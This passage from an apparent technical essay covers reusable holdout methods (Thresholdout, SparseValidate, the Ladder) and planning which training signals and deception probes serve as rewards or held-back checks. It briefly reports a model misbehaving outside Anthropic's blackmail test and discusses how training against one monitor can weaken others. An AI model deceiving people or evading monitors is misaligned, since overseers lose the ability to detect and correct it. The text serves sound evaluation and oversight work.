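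If developers fix the list of candidates in advance, they can correct for the number of comparisons. The correction fails when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, as it does here and in most model development.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that sits between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a measurement, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. (The paper's introduction says "training set" here, which must be a slip, since the analyst can already compute that average.)

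Because of the noise, changing any single holdout example would barely affect the answers. An analyst who can't learn about individual examples can't fit a model to them. The number of measurements the algorithm can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size.

The guarantee assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest, that each measurement lies between 0 and 1, and that the analyst never sees the holdout directly. Reinforcement learning can violate the first assumption because the model keeps producing new kinds of response during training, so a fixed set of labelled responses stops representing what it writes.

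A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, and the reasoning behind it suggests a rule for developers. If the answers so far contain k bits of information, they can have led the analyst to at most 2^k different situations, so the chance that the next check gives a misleading result is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. If that chance is one in a billion on fresh data, it is at most about one in a million after ten yes-or-no answers. One score reported to three decimal places contains about ten bits, so it can raise the chance as much as ten such answers can.

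Checks that nearly always pass reveal even less. A record of 1,000 checks with at most three failures contains about 27 bits, because a list of the failures is enough to reconstruct it. Developers can therefore safely run many more checks on the holdout if they use it to confirm results they already expect than if they use it to search for improvements.

### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar method for machine learning competitions. Their algorithm publishes a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. In the example with random answers, a margin of 3 points would mean that most lists return only the old score, so the developer would learn little about which lists to reverse.

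The Ladder places no limit on the number of submissions, k. For a test of n questions, its worst-case error is proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). If every score is published, as is usual, the error can grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can therefore multiply the error by 10 under the usual method, while the Ladder's worst-case error grows by a factor of about 1.3.

In return, the Ladder guarantees an accurate estimate only of the best result so far, not of every submission. The guarantee also assumes that the test questions are independent and that teams don't get around the limit by opening several accounts. The narrower goal makes the guarantee possible. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² queries that each depend on earlier answers.

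The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, even the best margin guarantees only that the published score is within about 16 percentage points of the true one, with 95% probability. A single score on 10,000 fresh questions is accurate to about 1 point. Many language model tests are far smaller. AIME, for example, has only 30 questions a year.

Actual errors can be much smaller than this worst case. When Blum and Hardt tried to inflate scores, the usual method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder had only a small bias. When they replayed the submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a competition website, the two methods produced leaderboards with no statistically significant differences, because the participants had hardly overfitted.

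Kaggle also bases the final ranking on a separate part of the test, for which participants never receive scores. This approach is better for most developers because it is simple and gives a far more precise result. The algorithms are more useful when an automated search submits thousands of candidates and new questions are expensive.

All these methods protect against fitting to particular questions, but not against training on the same type of question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in Anthropic's blackmail test, so it would probably have done well on a perfectly protected holdout of such scenarios too, even though it misbehaved elsewhere.

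### Assigning roles before training

Developers are less likely to turn a check into a target midway through a run if they have decided beforehand what each signal is for. A plan for a coding model might look like this:

| Signal | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| Program that grades the code | Reward |
| k2, with a weight for older samples | Penalty in the loss |
| Exact KL at each token | Plot |
| Probe A, reading a frozen model | Penalty in the reward |
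| Probe B, fitted to different data | Read at three planned checkpoints; may stop the run |
| Test set 1 | Choosing checkpoints and settings |
| Test set 2 | One score, after the last choice |

The plan makes it harder to respond to surprises. If Probe B proves much better than Probe A, developers will want to train on Probe B, but they would first need another check to replace it. Holding signals back also uses up data. When Anthropic split its preference data between a reward model for training and one for scoring, each learned from only half the data.

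Developers should test whether the signals they train on and the ones they hold back miss the same cases. Suppose Probe A and Probe B each miss 100 of 500 labelled deceptive responses. If their errors are independent, about 20 responses will escape both. If 80 escape both, Probe B catches only 20% of what Probe A misses, so it's a poor check on a model trained against Probe A. This test needs labelled examples of bad behaviour, and developers have to repeat it after training, because training against one monitor can also weaken others.

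Refitting a probe after training can show whether the old one failed because of drift. This requires new labels for the trained model's own responses. Developers should use the new probe only for measurement.

Independence between labels and graders also matters. When one model provides both, as Gemini did in *Features as Rewards*, it can make the same errors in both roles. A second grader from another company, or human experts checking a random sample, would cost more but could find these errors. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 1% of cases, the experts would need to check about 300 random cases and find no failures.

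A held-out check becomes less reliable each time developers fail it, change the training and try again. If every attempt produces a bad model with a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the first five passes is 67%. Developers should therefore report the number of attempts with the result, and replace the check after a planned number of failures. Few companies can afford to discard many training runs of an expensive model, so they may have to accept a less certain answer.

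Keeping a signal out of training also requires checking the software, since reasoning text reached graders by mistake at both Anthropic and OpenAI. To look for such leaks, a developer could insert a unique string into the reasoning during a short trial run and search every grader's input for it. The developer could also run this check throughout training on a small share of responses excluded from the updates.

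The record should cover decisions by people as well as by software, including who looked at each held-out score, when, and what they changed afterwards. Keeping this record takes time and is easy to neglect, but without it nobody can tell later whether a check was still independent when the model passed.
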